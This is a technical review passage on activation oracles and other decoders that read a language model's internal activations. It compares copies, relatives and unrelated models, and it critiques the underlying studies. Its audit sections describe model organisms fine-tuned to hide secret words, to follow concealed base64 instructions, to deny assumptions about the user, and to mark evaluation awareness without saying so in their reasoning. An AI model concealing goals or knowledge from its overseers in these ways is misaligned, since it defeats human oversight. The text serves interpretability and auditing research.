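The training activations come from layers a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the subject, and the prompt tells the oracle which layer it is reading. Most of the tests use the halfway layer. The injection takes place after the oracle's second layer. It adds the rescaled activation to the vector $h_i$ already at placeholder $i$, so the two terms have equal length. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between them, the length of the result is

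$$\|h'_i\| = \|h_i\| \sqrt{2(1 + \cos\theta_i)},$$

which is never more than twice the length of the original vector. The team had first tried LatentQA's method of replacing the placeholder's vector. During training, the vectors at the placeholders grew about 20-fold when the injection came after the first layer and about 100,000-fold when it came after the second. Switching to addition fixed the problem.

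The program switches the oracle's LoRA matrices off to compute the subject's activations and on to decode them. Training took about 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B, and 90 GPU-hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Karvonen and colleagues also trained oracles for Gemma-2-9B-IT and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The Haiku oracle differed in several ways, including that it was fully fine-tuned instead of trained with LoRA.

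### What training adds to the same weights

Karvonen and colleagues also tested each model as a decoder without any training. The starting weights are identical, so the difference in scores measures the effect of training. On seven classification datasets that the oracles had not trained on, the untrained models did little better than guessing, while the oracles generalized. The team suspects that the untrained models were sensitive to the prompt format rather than fundamentally unable to do the task.

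Training data also affected accuracy. Across 12 combinations of model and test, the full mixture gave the best result in ten and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. The amount of data explains only part of this. With the total fixed at 400,000 examples, using 60 percent of them for text prediction improved most of Qwen3-8B's scores, even though this left fewer question-and-answer examples. Increasing the total to a million examples improved them further.

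A decoder trained on the LatentQA dataset alone was more sensitive than the full oracle to the learning rate (the size of each training step). On a test of whether it could identify which gender a subject attributed to the user, it scored 91 percent at the best learning rate and 65 percent at the next best. The full oracle's scores barely changed over most of the learning rates the team tried.

All of these decoders are copies of their subjects. The original activation oracle paper does not test an unrelated decoder, so its results cannot show how much sharing weights or a representation space helps. A different model trained on the same million examples might do as well as the copy, or much worse. The LatentQA experiments have the same limitation, because Pan and colleagues always start the decoder as a copy.

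### Subjects with separate fine-tuning

Karvonen and colleagues also tested near-copy decoding, using each oracle without further training on fine-tuned versions of its original subject.

Each of the 20 Taboo models is a version of Gemma-2-9B-IT fine-tuned to hint at a secret word. The word never appears in the fine-tuning data, and 90 percent of that data is ordinary chat, included to make the secret less conspicuous. The researchers asked each model for its word, collected the model's activations on the text of that request, and asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method, which was based on the logit lens.

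Accuracy on Taboo depended heavily on which activations the oracle received. The 21 percent figure comes from using activations for the whole prompt. Using only the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn worked noticeably better. For the decoder trained on LatentQA data alone, this change raised accuracy from 4.4 to 21.6 percent, a gain as large as the oracle's lead over the earlier method. Karvonen and colleagues point out that auditors could not tune the choice of activations in a real audit because they would not know the answers.

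Another set of subjects, based on Llama-3.3-70B, receive an instruction in base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols, and follow it without revealing it. The oracle recovered the hidden instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. GPT-4.1 condensed the oracle's conversational answers into the short phrases that the scoring required. Scores may be so much higher than in Taboo because the prompt in this game contains the secret in encoded form, whereas the secret in Taboo exists only in the altered weights.

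A third group of subjects assume that the user is a man or a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. The oracle identified the assumed gender 97 percent of the time from the whole prompt and 99.5 percent of the time from its last ten tokens. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

These comparisons cover only methods that use the model's internals. A simple method that needs no activations is to let the subject continue a message that begins "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat the best method of this kind in only two of the three games.

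The final audit used six subjects, versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, encourage dangerous sports or give bad medical advice. Here the oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's on the same text,

$$v = h_{\text{tuned}} - h_{\text{original}}.$$

The subtraction only makes sense if the two models use their directions in nearly the same way. The text was a harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, so anything about finance or medicine had to come from the fine-tuning. A GPT-5 agent read ten of the oracle's descriptions, queried both models and proposed a topic for the training. Another model graded the proposal from 1 to 5.

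The oracle and the activation difference lens, an earlier method that needs tuning for each task, both scored about 2 on average. Under the grading guide, a 2 means that the agent roughly identified the topic, and a 3 or more requires some sign that the model is misaligned or that its training was unsafe. However, half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, and only one of the six models showed significant misalignment outside its topic, on 18 percent of answers, so there was little broader misbehavior to find in the other five. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat 2 as close to the maximum. This is plausible, although an agent could in principle have noticed that the medical advice was bad. Two methods that both score about 2 may still differ in ways that this test can't detect.

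A later study, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), tested an oracle on a more heavily altered subject. The subject was Qwen3.5-27B after training on about 164,000 invented documents and two further stages of training. It adds a section sign (§) to its reply when it recognizes a prompt as a test, but usually doesn't mention this in its reasoning. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3.5-27B read an activation from just before the reasoning began and had to choose between "evaluation" and "deployment".

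The measure was AUC, the probability that a reply with the sign gets a higher score than a reply without it, where 0.5 is chance. The oracle's median AUC over four benchmarks was 0.632, using the best of 18 ways of asking the question and reading the answer. With the LoRA matrices switched off, the same setup scored 0.362.

The untrained copy's AUC was below 0.5, which means its scores tended to be in the wrong order. Reversing them would give 0.638, so its output carried about as much information as the oracle's. Even without reversal, the untrained copy reached 0.580 with the best of its own 18 setups. Training was useful because an auditor without labels wouldn't know to reverse the scores, but there is little sign that it extracted more from the vector. Donnelly and colleagues got somewhat better results from the best linear probe (0.661) and a relative of the logit lens (0.717), but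 they consider none of these methods reliable.

### Why small weight changes may leave a space readable

An oracle trained on the original model can only read a fine-tuned one if the meanings of most directions survive the fine-tuning. There is a simple reason to expect this with LoRA. LoRA changes a weight matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ the same number of rows. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, a study from July 2026, that number is 32 for the subjects. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the update has about 262,000 free parameters, less than 2 percent of the matrix's 16.8 million entries.

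Such an update can't rotate the whole space. Rotating everything a matrix writes into the residual stream means replacing $W$ with

$$QW = W + (Q - I)W,$$

where $Q$ is the rotation and $I$ leaves vectors unchanged. A typical rotation moves every direction, so for an invertible $W$ the added term would have rank 4,096, meaning that it acts along 4,096 independent directions. The update $BA$ acts along at most 32. It also leaves the initial vectors for the tokens alone, so every text starts out in the same place as before. Separately trained models have no such anchor.

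The argument has limits. A low rank restricts the number of directions in which a matrix can change but not the size of the change, and small changes can build up over dozens of layers. Full fine-tuning has no rank limit.

The July 2026 study also provides some direct evidence. Its subjects are versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to play Taboo. The researchers averaged the activations of a fine-tuned subject and of the original model on the same kind of prompt, then used the logit lens to convert the difference between the two averages into token probabilities. When the subject was giving hints, the secret word usually ranked high. Fine-tuning had apparently stored the secret along a direction that the original model already used for that word, which is the kind of change that an oracle trained on the original could read. The signal was much weaker when the subject was refusing to answer or talking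 about something else, and sometimes no stronger than in a control with shuffled labels.

### Oracles trained on the altered subject

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found that oracles were less accurate when they trained on the exact model they would later read. This is the opposite of what we would expect if accuracy depended on familiarity with the subject's activations.

The study used five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag and book. For each word, the researchers fine-tuned four versions of Qwen3-8B. Two were cooperative and gave hints, and two were strict and refused attempts to extract the word. One of each pair was trained only on the game, and the other on an equal mix of the game and ordinary chat. The researchers then trained an oracle for each of the 20 subjects and one for the original model. Every oracle started from the original Qwen3-8B weights and used the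 same training data and settings, so the oracles differed only in which model supplied the activations.

The table shows how often (in percent) each type of oracle found the secret of a cooperative subject trained only on the game. The results are averages over five situations, including giving a hint, refusing, and discussing an unrelated topic.

| The oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Word or close associate |
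|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94 | 99 |
| A subject with a different secret word | 71 | 86 |
| A subject with the same secret word | 35 | 51 |

Training on any altered subject reduced accuracy, and training on a subject with the same secret reduced it much more. The larger drop was mostly limited to that secret word. For example, an oracle trained on the leaf subject gave the correct answer a lower probability when it was "leaf" than when it was most of the other words. With strict subjects, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller, but matching the oracle to the subject still didn't reliably improve accuracy.

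The 94 percent can't be compared with the 21 percent that Karvonen and colleagues reported. In this study the activations came from the subject's own replies, and the wording of a hint about a leaf contains plenty of clues. The subjects in the table had trained only on the game, while ordinary chat made up nine-tenths of the training data for the earlier subjects.

The oracles' internal state still contained the secret word, but they failed to turn that information into an answer. A linear probe that the researchers trained on the oracles' layer 33 activations identified the word far more often than the 20% expected from guessing. Removing the oracle's LoRA changes from layers 18 to 23 restored more of the correct word's probability than removing them from any other range of layers. The researchers interpret this as a change in how the oracle routes information to its output. However, they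 injected the subject's activations at layer 18, so layers 18 to 23 are also the first to process them, and the problem may begin as soon as the oracle starts processing them.

One possible cause is that the secret became background. Suppose that each activation of the leaf subject is the sum of a part $u(x)$ that depends on the text $x$ and a fixed trace $c$ of the secret:

$$h(x) = u(x) + c.$$

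The trace is present in every training example but is rarely relevant to the right answer, so an oracle can reduce its training error by learning to ignore $c$. An oracle trained on the original model does not encounter this constant trace in training, so it can detect the secret more easily when it reads the altered subject.

Another experiment fits this explanation. The researchers trained subjects with two secrets, leaf and moon, and read them with oracles that had each been trained on a subject with only one of those secrets. The leaf oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the moon oracle did the reverse. Both oracles read the same activations, so the blind spot must have come from the oracle's training. The researchers didn't identify the exact mechanism, and they tested only one base model, five words and LoRA fine-tuning.

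The result is a reason not to match an oracle's training activations too closely to the model under audit. It is not evidence against sharing weights, because every oracle in the study started from the same copy of Qwen3-8B. None started from a fine-tuned subject's own weights, so that form of matching remains untested. The researchers suggest varying the range of concepts present during training. If the background explanation is right, an oracle trained on many subjects with different secrets should have no single trace to learn to ignore.

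## How far do other models fall behind when given the same training?

All the trained decoders described so far began as copies of the subject, or of the model the subject was fine-tuned from. Belinda Li and colleagues tested how much that starting point matters by giving other models the same training, in a study released in November 2025 and revised in 2026. Close relatives of the subject did about as well as the subject. Qwen3-8B, which is from another family, scored 6 points lower on the kind of vector it had trained on and 29 points lower on a kind it had not.

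### Five decoders and one set of descriptions

The subject model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the training vectors were its sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs with about 131,000 features for each layer. Each feature had a short description from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features. A language model wrote these descriptions from the texts that activated each feature most strongly.

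Each decoder learned to produce Neuronpedia's description of a feature in response to a question such as "What does x mean at layer 12?", with the feature's direction inserted at the input layer in place of a token. Every decoder learned from the same descriptions, so the quality or quantity of training data can't explain differences in their scores.

The team chose decoders that differed from the subject, Llama-3.1-8B, in as few ways as possible. Llama-3-8B has the same architecture and nearly the same training, but the subject was also trained on longer texts and more languages. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds only chat training, and Llama-3.1-70B differs mainly in size. Qwen3-8B is about the subject's size but has 36 layers instead of 32 and was trained on different data, about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages compared with Llama's 15 trillion.

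The tests covered three kinds of vector: 1,550 SAE features held out of training, whole activations that Llama-3.1-8B computed on ordinary web text, and differences between two activations, such as those from "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". No decoder had trained on the second or third kind.

For held-out features, the language-model judge could compare each answer with Neuronpedia's description. Whole activations have no reference description, so the team used simulator scores. The activity of a vector $v$ at token $t$ of a text $x$ is its inner product with the subject's activation there,

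$$a_v(x,t) = \langle h_{\ell,t}(x),\, v\rangle.$$

If $v$ is itself an activation, a good description tells the simulator which other tokens produce activations that point in a similar direction.

### Relatives and an outsider

The table shows judge scores for held-out features and simulator scores for whole activations, both multiplied by 100.

| Decoder | Held-out features (judge) | Whole activations (simulator) |
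|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the subject) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Llama-3-8B matched the subject on both tests, even though its weights are different and it never computed any of the activations it was asked to describe. The chat version was slightly ahead on held-out features and about three points behind on whole activations. Li and colleagues' claim that the two base models consistently beat the chat version isn't true of the judge scores, where all three models are within a point of one another. Differences that small are probably noise, since the standard errors in the team's similar test on Gemma were about 0.9 points.

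The study's main conclusion is that fine-tuned copies of a model explain it better than other models do. The scores support a slightly different claim, because the subject's own copy had no advantage over a close relative, Llama-3-8B. Whatever helps the copy must be something it shares with Llama-3-8B, and the team suggests this is the similarity of their activations.

Llama-3.1-70B, though more distantly related, also did significantly worse than the two small base models. The size of the gap depended on how the team prepared the projection into its wider activation space. Weak language skills or missing knowledge are unlikely explanations, because Llama-3.1-70B is far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter model and was trained on the same kind of data.

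Qwen reached 92 percent of the subject's score on held-out features but only 42 percent on whole activations, where two baselines beat it. Copying the description of the most similar training feature, which needs no decoder, scored 38.9. The subject, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 43.3 when it read its own activations through SelfIE without any training, 22 points more than the trained Qwen. SelfIE's five attempts per vector helped it, but they are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

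The pattern suggests something about what Qwen had learned. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a fixed vector plus a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i.$$

Suppose that Qwen's training had produced a linear map $\Pi$ that turned each Llama direction $d_i$ into Qwen's own direction for the same meaning. The map would then have worked on sums as well, since

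$$\Pi h \approx \Pi b + \sum_i a_i\, \Pi d_i,$$

and Qwen would have received something close to one of its own activations. Its collapse on whole activations suggests that it had learned to recognize many separate directions without learning a general translation between the two spaces. The Llama decoders also trained only on single features, but their layers had handled sums of nearly the same directions throughout their original training. The team did not test this explanation directly.

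### Checking the comparison

The team did not train all the decoders the same way, which may have skewed the comparison. It fully fine-tuned Qwen, Llama-3-8B and the chat version, but used LoRA for the 70B model because full fine-tuning was too expensive. When the team trained the subject's copy both ways, its judge score was 76.0 with LoRA and 76.2 with full fine-tuning, so the training method is unlikely to explain why the 70B model lagged. The method can't explain Qwen's deficit, because Qwen and the copy in the table were both fully fine-tuned.

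The other problem, which is harder to dismiss, is that Li and colleagues give conflicting information about activation sizes. They state that Qwen3-8B needed a randomly initialized projection because its activations were a different size from Llama's. But their appendix gives a size of 4,096 for both models, so no projection was necessary. Either Qwen had a projection anyway, or the statement is a mistake.

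An unnecessary projection could have lowered Qwen's accuracy. The team's method uses a separate 4,096 by 4,096 matrix for each of the subject's layers. Each matrix has about 16.8 million entries, or roughly 520 million across the 31 layers with training data. Each would start out random and learn only from its own layer's features. A decoder without projections can apply what it learns from one layer to all the others, and the trained decoder seems to have done so. In a test on 100 prompts, 77 percent of the tokens in its answers stayed the same when the team removed the layer number, and 75 percent stayed the same when the team gave a wrong one.

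But feeding Llama's vectors straight into Qwen would not have given it a good start either, because the two models were trained separately and the team found almost no similarity between their raw activations. The projections also add trainable parameters, which might have helped Qwen. Qwen would probably have trailed the Llama decoders with or without the projections, but the size of the gap is less certain than it looks in the table.

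Two models can have activation vectors of the same size without being compatible, as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B do. *SAEExplainer* (2026), a system for describing SAE features, uses the chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-8B to decode features of the corresponding base models, on the grounds that matching vector sizes ensure alignment. The chat versions are a sensible choice because they descend from the base models, and would remain so even if they needed a projection.

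The judge introduces some noise of its own. Its 81.25 percent agreement with human ratings includes partial credit for near misses. When a person and the judge each decided which of two answers was closer to its reference, they made the same choice in 64 of 100 cases and opposite choices in only three. Of 100 answers examined after scoring zero, only about 27 percent were clear mistakes by the decoder. Poor reference descriptions accounted for 43.5 percent and judge errors for 11 percent, and most of the rest involved features that are active too rarely to describe well. For one feature that responds to phrases such as "rather than", Neuronpedia's description referred to algorithms, but the decoder correctly identified comparisons and contrasts.

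These errors lower every decoder's score, so 76.2 probably understates how well the best decoders do. They are less likely to distort the ranking, because the same judge scored all the decoders against the same references. They also don't affect the larger gap, which comes from simulator scores.

### The same test on Gemma

Llama-3.1-8B might have been an easy subject for Llama decoders, or Qwen an unusually poor decoder. Li and colleagues repeated part of the study with Google's Gemma-2-9B as the subject, so Llama had to decode another model's activations. The table shows judge scores on held-out features.

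| Decoder or baseline | Judge score |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 57.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B (copy of the subject) | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.5 |
| Nearest training feature, same layer | 33.1 |
| Nearest training feature, any layer | 32.4 |
| Untrained SelfIE, best of five | 24.1 |

Llama, the outsider, again scored lowest among the trained decoders, 9 points behind the copy of Gemma, the subject model. Although Llama had decoded its own features very well, here it did barely better than copying the description of the nearest training feature. Its low score can't be compared directly with its 76.2 in the main study, because Gemma's features and their descriptions are different, and even Gemma scored only 43.5 on them.

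The most surprising result is that Gemma's chat version scored 13.7 points higher than the subject's own copy. The team thinks chat training adds abilities that matter more here than a slight loss of alignment with the subject. If so, a decoder's general skill can outweigh the disadvantage of coming from another model family, which was only 9 points in this test. The team did not try Llama's chat version on Gemma, which would have settled the question. If chat training raised Llama's score as much as it raised Gemma's, Llama would overtake the copy of the subject. But chat training made less than a point of difference on Llama's own features, so such a large gain can't be assumed.

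The replication covers only held-out features, the kind of vector on which Qwen had come fairly close. The much larger gap on whole activations has been measured for only one subject and one unrelated decoder of similar size.

### Predicting what a patch will do

Li and colleagues trained decoders to describe vectors and also to predict the results of activation patching, an experiment in which a researcher replaces part of a model's internal state and checks whether its answer changes.

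Suppose the subject model reads "Paris is the capital of" and must choose from a short list of countries. Researchers replace the activations at one token with activations from a second run on text beginning with "Rome". Depending on the token and the layers, the answer may change from France to Italy or stay the same. To get enough changed answers, the researchers replaced the activations in a quarter of the layers at once, using a single vector averaged over those layers. The decoder received the original text, the token's position, the layers and the vector, and had to predict whether the answer would change and what it would be.

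The team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on this task, each with both models as subjects, and did the same for a second task about hints in exam questions. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were completely correct.

| Task | Subject | Copy of the subject | The other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 |
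| Removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 |

Training was essential for patching. Without it, Qwen was right about itself 5.0 percent of the time and Llama 3.2 percent.

Testing both directions makes it possible to separate general skill from the advantage of being a copy. Suppose that a score is the sum of the decoder's skill, the subject's predictability and a bonus $\delta$ when the two are the same model. If Qwen is the more skilled decoder, this widens the gap when Qwen is the subject and narrows it by the same amount when Llama is. Averaging the two gaps removes the effect:

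$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(64.0 - 54.1) + (48.6 - 41.7)\big] = 8.4.$$

Under this simple model, being a copy is worth about 8 points in the patching task, and Qwen's greater skill only 1.5.

Most of those 8 points apparently don't come from reading the activation. The team retrained each subject's copy without the activation, leaving only the text, the token and the layers, and the copy still outscored the other model trained with it. With Qwen as the subject, its copy's score fell from 64.0 to 59.9, compared with 54.1 for Llama with the activation. With Llama as the subject, its copy's score fell from 48.6 to 45.2, compared with 41.7 for Qwen with the activation.

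The copy probably does so well because it shares the subject's knowledge and behavior. To be fully correct, a decoder has to name the subject's answer, even when that answer is wrong. A copy gives the same answers from the start, whereas the other model has to learn them from examples. The copy would have this advantage even if the two models' activations were in the same format.

The vectors were readable. In a separate test, the team trained Llama to say where in a text a vector had come from, and it named the right token and layers 98.7 percent of the time. The activation contributed little to the patching scores because the other inputs already revealed so much about the outcome. Dividing the gap exactly would also require the score of an unrelated decoder trained without the activation, which the team does not report.

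### A gap without any activations

In the hint task, the subject answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, with an added line such as "Hint: The answer is B". The decoder receives the question and the hint, but no activation, and must predict whether removing the hint would change the subject's answer and, if so, to which letter.

The advantage of being a copy was larger on this task than in patching. With Qwen as the subject, its copy scored 83.4 and Llama scored 58.1. With Llama as the subject, its copy scored 63.8 and Qwen scored 56.7. Averaged over the two subjects, the copy's advantage was about 16 points. Scores on the two tasks aren't on a common scale, so this advantage isn't necessarily twice as important as the one in patching. The decoders had no activation vectors to read on this task, so compatible activations can't explain the copy's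 advantage.

The decoder has to predict how the subject would answer the question without the hint, and a copy of the subject can come close by answering the question itself. If Llama uses its own answer when Qwen is the subject, it will be right only as often as the two models agree. Llama can learn some patterns in Qwen's answers from the training examples, but it can't easily learn which of thousands of exam questions Qwen gets wrong.

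This result also changed between versions of the study. In the first version, Qwen predicted both models' behavior better than Llama did, and Llama's predictions of its own new answers were no better than guessing among the four letters. Li and colleagues still saw signs of a self-advantage, because each decoder did better on itself than on the other model. In the revised version, Llama predicted its own behavior better than Qwen did. The revision strengthens their case, but it also shows the result depends on details of the set-up. For example, the two subject models received differently worded hints, because the team needed enough cases of both changed and unchanged answers for each.

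Later work by some of the same researchers offers a more specific explanation. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues report that models trained to explain a similar model's predictions often end up describing their own current behavior more faithfully than the behavior of the model they were trained to explain. Training on explanations may therefore teach a decoder to report on itself, which gives the right answer when the decoder is a copy of the subject but can give a wrong one when it is an unrelated model.

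The effect depends on how well the training answers match the decoder's own behavior. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) varied this match for Qwen3-8B on hint questions. At every training step, the researchers generated new answers. A fixed fraction agreed with what the model would currently do, and the rest were random alternatives. When at least 70 percent agreed, the model's explanations fitted its own current behavior better than that of the original model. At 60 percent or less, they described both poorly. Llama might fail to learn from Qwen's answers for a similar reason, if the two models disagree often enough. However, random alternatives are harder to learn than another model's consistent habits, so the 70 percent threshold may not apply there.

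### Two text-only tests that disagree

Other researchers have asked whether models explain their own behavior better than outsiders do, also without injecting activations. The clearest negative result comes from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which used almost the same pair of models. The researchers collected cases in which a model did something unexpected, then edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, a model misread a piece of code because of two parameter names, and renaming the parameters almost eliminated the error. The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change the behavior.

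Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 of these questions about Qwen, and did the same with an equal number about Llama. On well over a thousand new questions about each subject, the other model did as well as the subject. The researchers are unsure why this result differs from the one on the hint task. They suggest that the self-advantage may be fragile, or may appear only after a model has learned the subject's general habits. That would take longer with varied questions than with a single type of hint.

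Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a small advantage for self-explanation. They asked models to make a judgment, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain it. Another model then used the explanation to predict the first model's answer in a similar case. The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

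$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 points for Gemma 3 up to 4.3 points for GPT-5. The measure is a share of the remaining errors, so a few points correspond to only about one extra correct prediction in a hundred. They acknowledge that part of the advantage may come from access to the model's written reasoning. The Gemma models, which don't produce such reasoning, had the smallest advantage.

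The outside models had no training on the subject's behavior in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, but in *Would This Change Your Answer?* they had thousands of examples and caught up. This difference in training can't fully explain the studies' different results, because Llama also had thousands of examples in the hint task and remained 25 points behind Qwen.

### The source of a common claim

The survey by Barez and colleagues states that starting the decoder from a copy of the subject model usually works better, but gives no citation for this. The preceding sentence cites four papers only as examples of this approach. Two of them, the original papers on LatentQA and activation oracles, did not test an unrelated decoder.

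The claim is most likely based on the comparison by Belinda Li and colleagues. Li co-wrote the survey, which cites their study nearby when it defines the broader hypothesis that models have privileged access to their own computations. If this is the source, "usually" is based on two subject models for feature descriptions and two for patching, with only one unrelated model for comparison in each case. In the feature tests, copies of the subject model also did not beat its close relatives, and on Gemma a relative was clearly better.

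Barez and colleagues are more cautious about the hypothesis. They say privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions, and they cite a study in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) than that of other models.

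## Can a decoder from another model family be made to work?

Belinda Li and colleagues' Qwen decoder did badly on Llama's whole activations, but they had trained it only on single features. In two other studies, researchers trained decoders from other model families to answer questions about ordinary text, with very different results. In one, Mistral's Ministral-8B answered 8 percent of questions about Llama's activations correctly, compared with 61 percent for a copy of Llama. In the other, Qwen3-4B, which is half Llama's size, scored almost as high as a copy of Llama.

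### Ministral as a decoder for Llama

Millicent Li and colleagues trained Ministral-8B-Instruct as a LatentQA decoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same settings as when they trained Llama on its own activations. Activations have 4,096 entries in both models, so they inserted Llama's vectors into Ministral unchanged, without fitting a mapping between the two models. Ministral had to learn to interpret the vectors from the LatentQA examples alone.

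The test used the six attribute tasks from Patchscopes, which LatentQA's training data doesn't cover. The table shows percent accuracy for activations from layer 15.

| Task | Llama decodes Llama | Ministral decodes Ministral | Ministral decodes Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 78 | 80 | 0 |
| Food's country of origin | 30 | 52 | 8 |
| Athlete's position | 68 | 60 | 5 |
| Athlete's sport | 83 | 78 | 20 |
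| Product's maker | 66 | 69 | 5 |
| Star's constellation | 42 | 40 | 8 |
| Average | 61 | 63 | 8 |

Ministral decodes its own activations well, slightly better on average than Llama decodes its own. Its low score in the last column must therefore come from the pairing or from how the team trained it.

The paper compares the 8 percent with an average of 64 percent for Llama. According to the caption, both figures come from a single layer, but the Llama row repeats averages over layers 1 to 15 from another table. The correct single-layer average is 61 percent, so the mistake hardly changes the drop.

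Ministral's wrong answers were fluent. It decoded activations from a text about paella as a claim that the dish came from Japan, and activations from a text about a battalion in Vietnam as a claim that a new species of butterfly came from Australia. The team picked these examples because they were failures, but it also reports that most outputs were far from the right answer.

Ministral did better on questions like the ones it had trained on. In one example, the subject's instructions called for metaphors from art and design, and Ministral answered that the assistant would express itself creatively and artistically. An appendix calls this performance adequate but gives only a few examples and no score. Millicent Li and colleagues say that inadequate training may explain the poor results elsewhere, and they don't claim that cross-model decoding is impossible.

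They also tried Patchscopes, using part of the LatentQA data to fit an affine map from Llama's activations to Ministral's. Ministral averaged 8 percent on Llama's activations, compared with 12 percent for Llama. This result is weak evidence about the map, because Ministral also scored only about 8 percent on its own activations, which need no map. Patchscopes scores were also unstable. Llama's same-model average under the any-layer rule rose from 38 to 49 percent when the team ran the test one computation at a time instead of in parallel.

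### From one vector to 64 soft tokens

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (UAV) puts much more work into connecting the two models. In the main experiment, the subject is again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the decoder is Qwen3-4B. The decoder receives a single activation, taken from layer 27 at the last token of a text of up to 64 tokens, and has to answer a question about that text.

An adapter first converts the activation into 64 soft tokens. These are vectors that take the place of ordinary tokens at the decoder's input but don't have to correspond to any real word. The adapter begins by multiplying the activation $h$ by a large matrix $W$ and splitting the result into eight vectors of the decoder's own size, which is 2,560 entries:

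$$C = \mathrm{reshape}(Wh + b), \qquad C \in \mathbb{R}^{8 \times 2560}.$$

Each row of $C$ is a different linear view of the same activation. The adapter also contains 64 learned vectors, called queries, which start out the same for every input. They collect information from $C$ through attention. Leaving out normalisation and some other details, the update is

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(QW_q)(CW_k)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) CW_v,$$

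where the rows of $Q$ are the queries, the $W$ matrices are learned and $d_h$ is a scaling constant. A small network then processes each query separately. After two rounds of this, the 64 queries become the soft tokens.

The matrix at the start has about 84 million parameters and each of the two rounds has about 79 million, for a total of 241 million. Each layer of each subject needs its own adapter.

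Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers freeze Qwen and train the adapter so that Qwen can reproduce the original text from the soft tokens. They use about 357,000 texts, including Wikipedia entries, news, scientific abstracts, tweets and requests to chatbots. In the second, they train the adapter together with LoRA matrices in Qwen on about 951,000 questions and answers. Skipping the first stage lowers the scores.

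A decoder that has seen so many questions might learn to give plausible answers without using the activation, so the researchers tested several controls. In one, Qwen received no activation, and in another it received soft tokens from a random, untrained adapter. They also trained an adapter on activations paired with the wrong texts, and tested the finished decoder with its LoRA matrices but without soft tokens.

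Untrained Qwen did badly, especially on facts, and random soft tokens didn't help. The LoRA matrices alone raised scores considerably on questions about tone, emotion or topic, where a typical answer is often nearly right. But on facts and summaries, the complete system did much better than the matrices alone. The soft tokens therefore carry information about the particular text, although these controls don't show that the answers require any information beyond the text itself.

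### Qwen against Llama on Llama's activations

The researchers tested UAV on 1,500 questions: 700 about facts, 593 about matters such as tone and topic, and 207 requests for a summary. The table shows how closely each decoder's answers matched the reference answers when the subject was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Decoder | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | Llama-3.1-8B (the subject) | 0.286 | 0.379 |
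| LatentQA | Llama-3.1-8B (the subject) | 0.285 | 0.370 |
| UAV | Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Activation oracle | Llama-3.1-8B (the subject) | 0.273 | 0.362 |
| SelfIE | Llama-3.1-8B (the subject) | 0.066 | −0.136 |
| Patchscopes | Llama-3.1-8B (the subject) | 0.071 | −0.147 |

With UAV, Qwen came within 0.01 of Llama on BERTScore and roughly matched the two older trained methods, even though both of those used copies of the subject. The comparison between the two UAV decoders is the most useful because they use the same method.

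Llama's small lead came entirely from the questions about facts, where it was ahead by 0.030 on ROUGE-L and 0.019 on BERTScore. On the other two kinds of question, the decoders were within 0.006 of each other on both measures, and Qwen was slightly ahead on summaries. The researchers suggest that exact facts are more sensitive to small errors in alignment. An error that turns one town into a neighboring one makes a factual answer wrong but hardly affects a summary.

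The researchers checked whether the lead could be due to chance by repeatedly resampling the test questions and recalculating the difference between the decoders' scores. The table shows the average difference and its 95 percent confidence interval. A positive number means the subject's own decoder scored higher than Qwen3-4B.

| Subject | Measure | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ROUGE-L | 0.012 | 0.002 to 0.022 |
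| Llama-3.1-8B | BERTScore | 0.010 | −0.000 to 0.020 |
| Gemma-3-4B | ROUGE-L | 0.004 | −0.006 to 0.015 |
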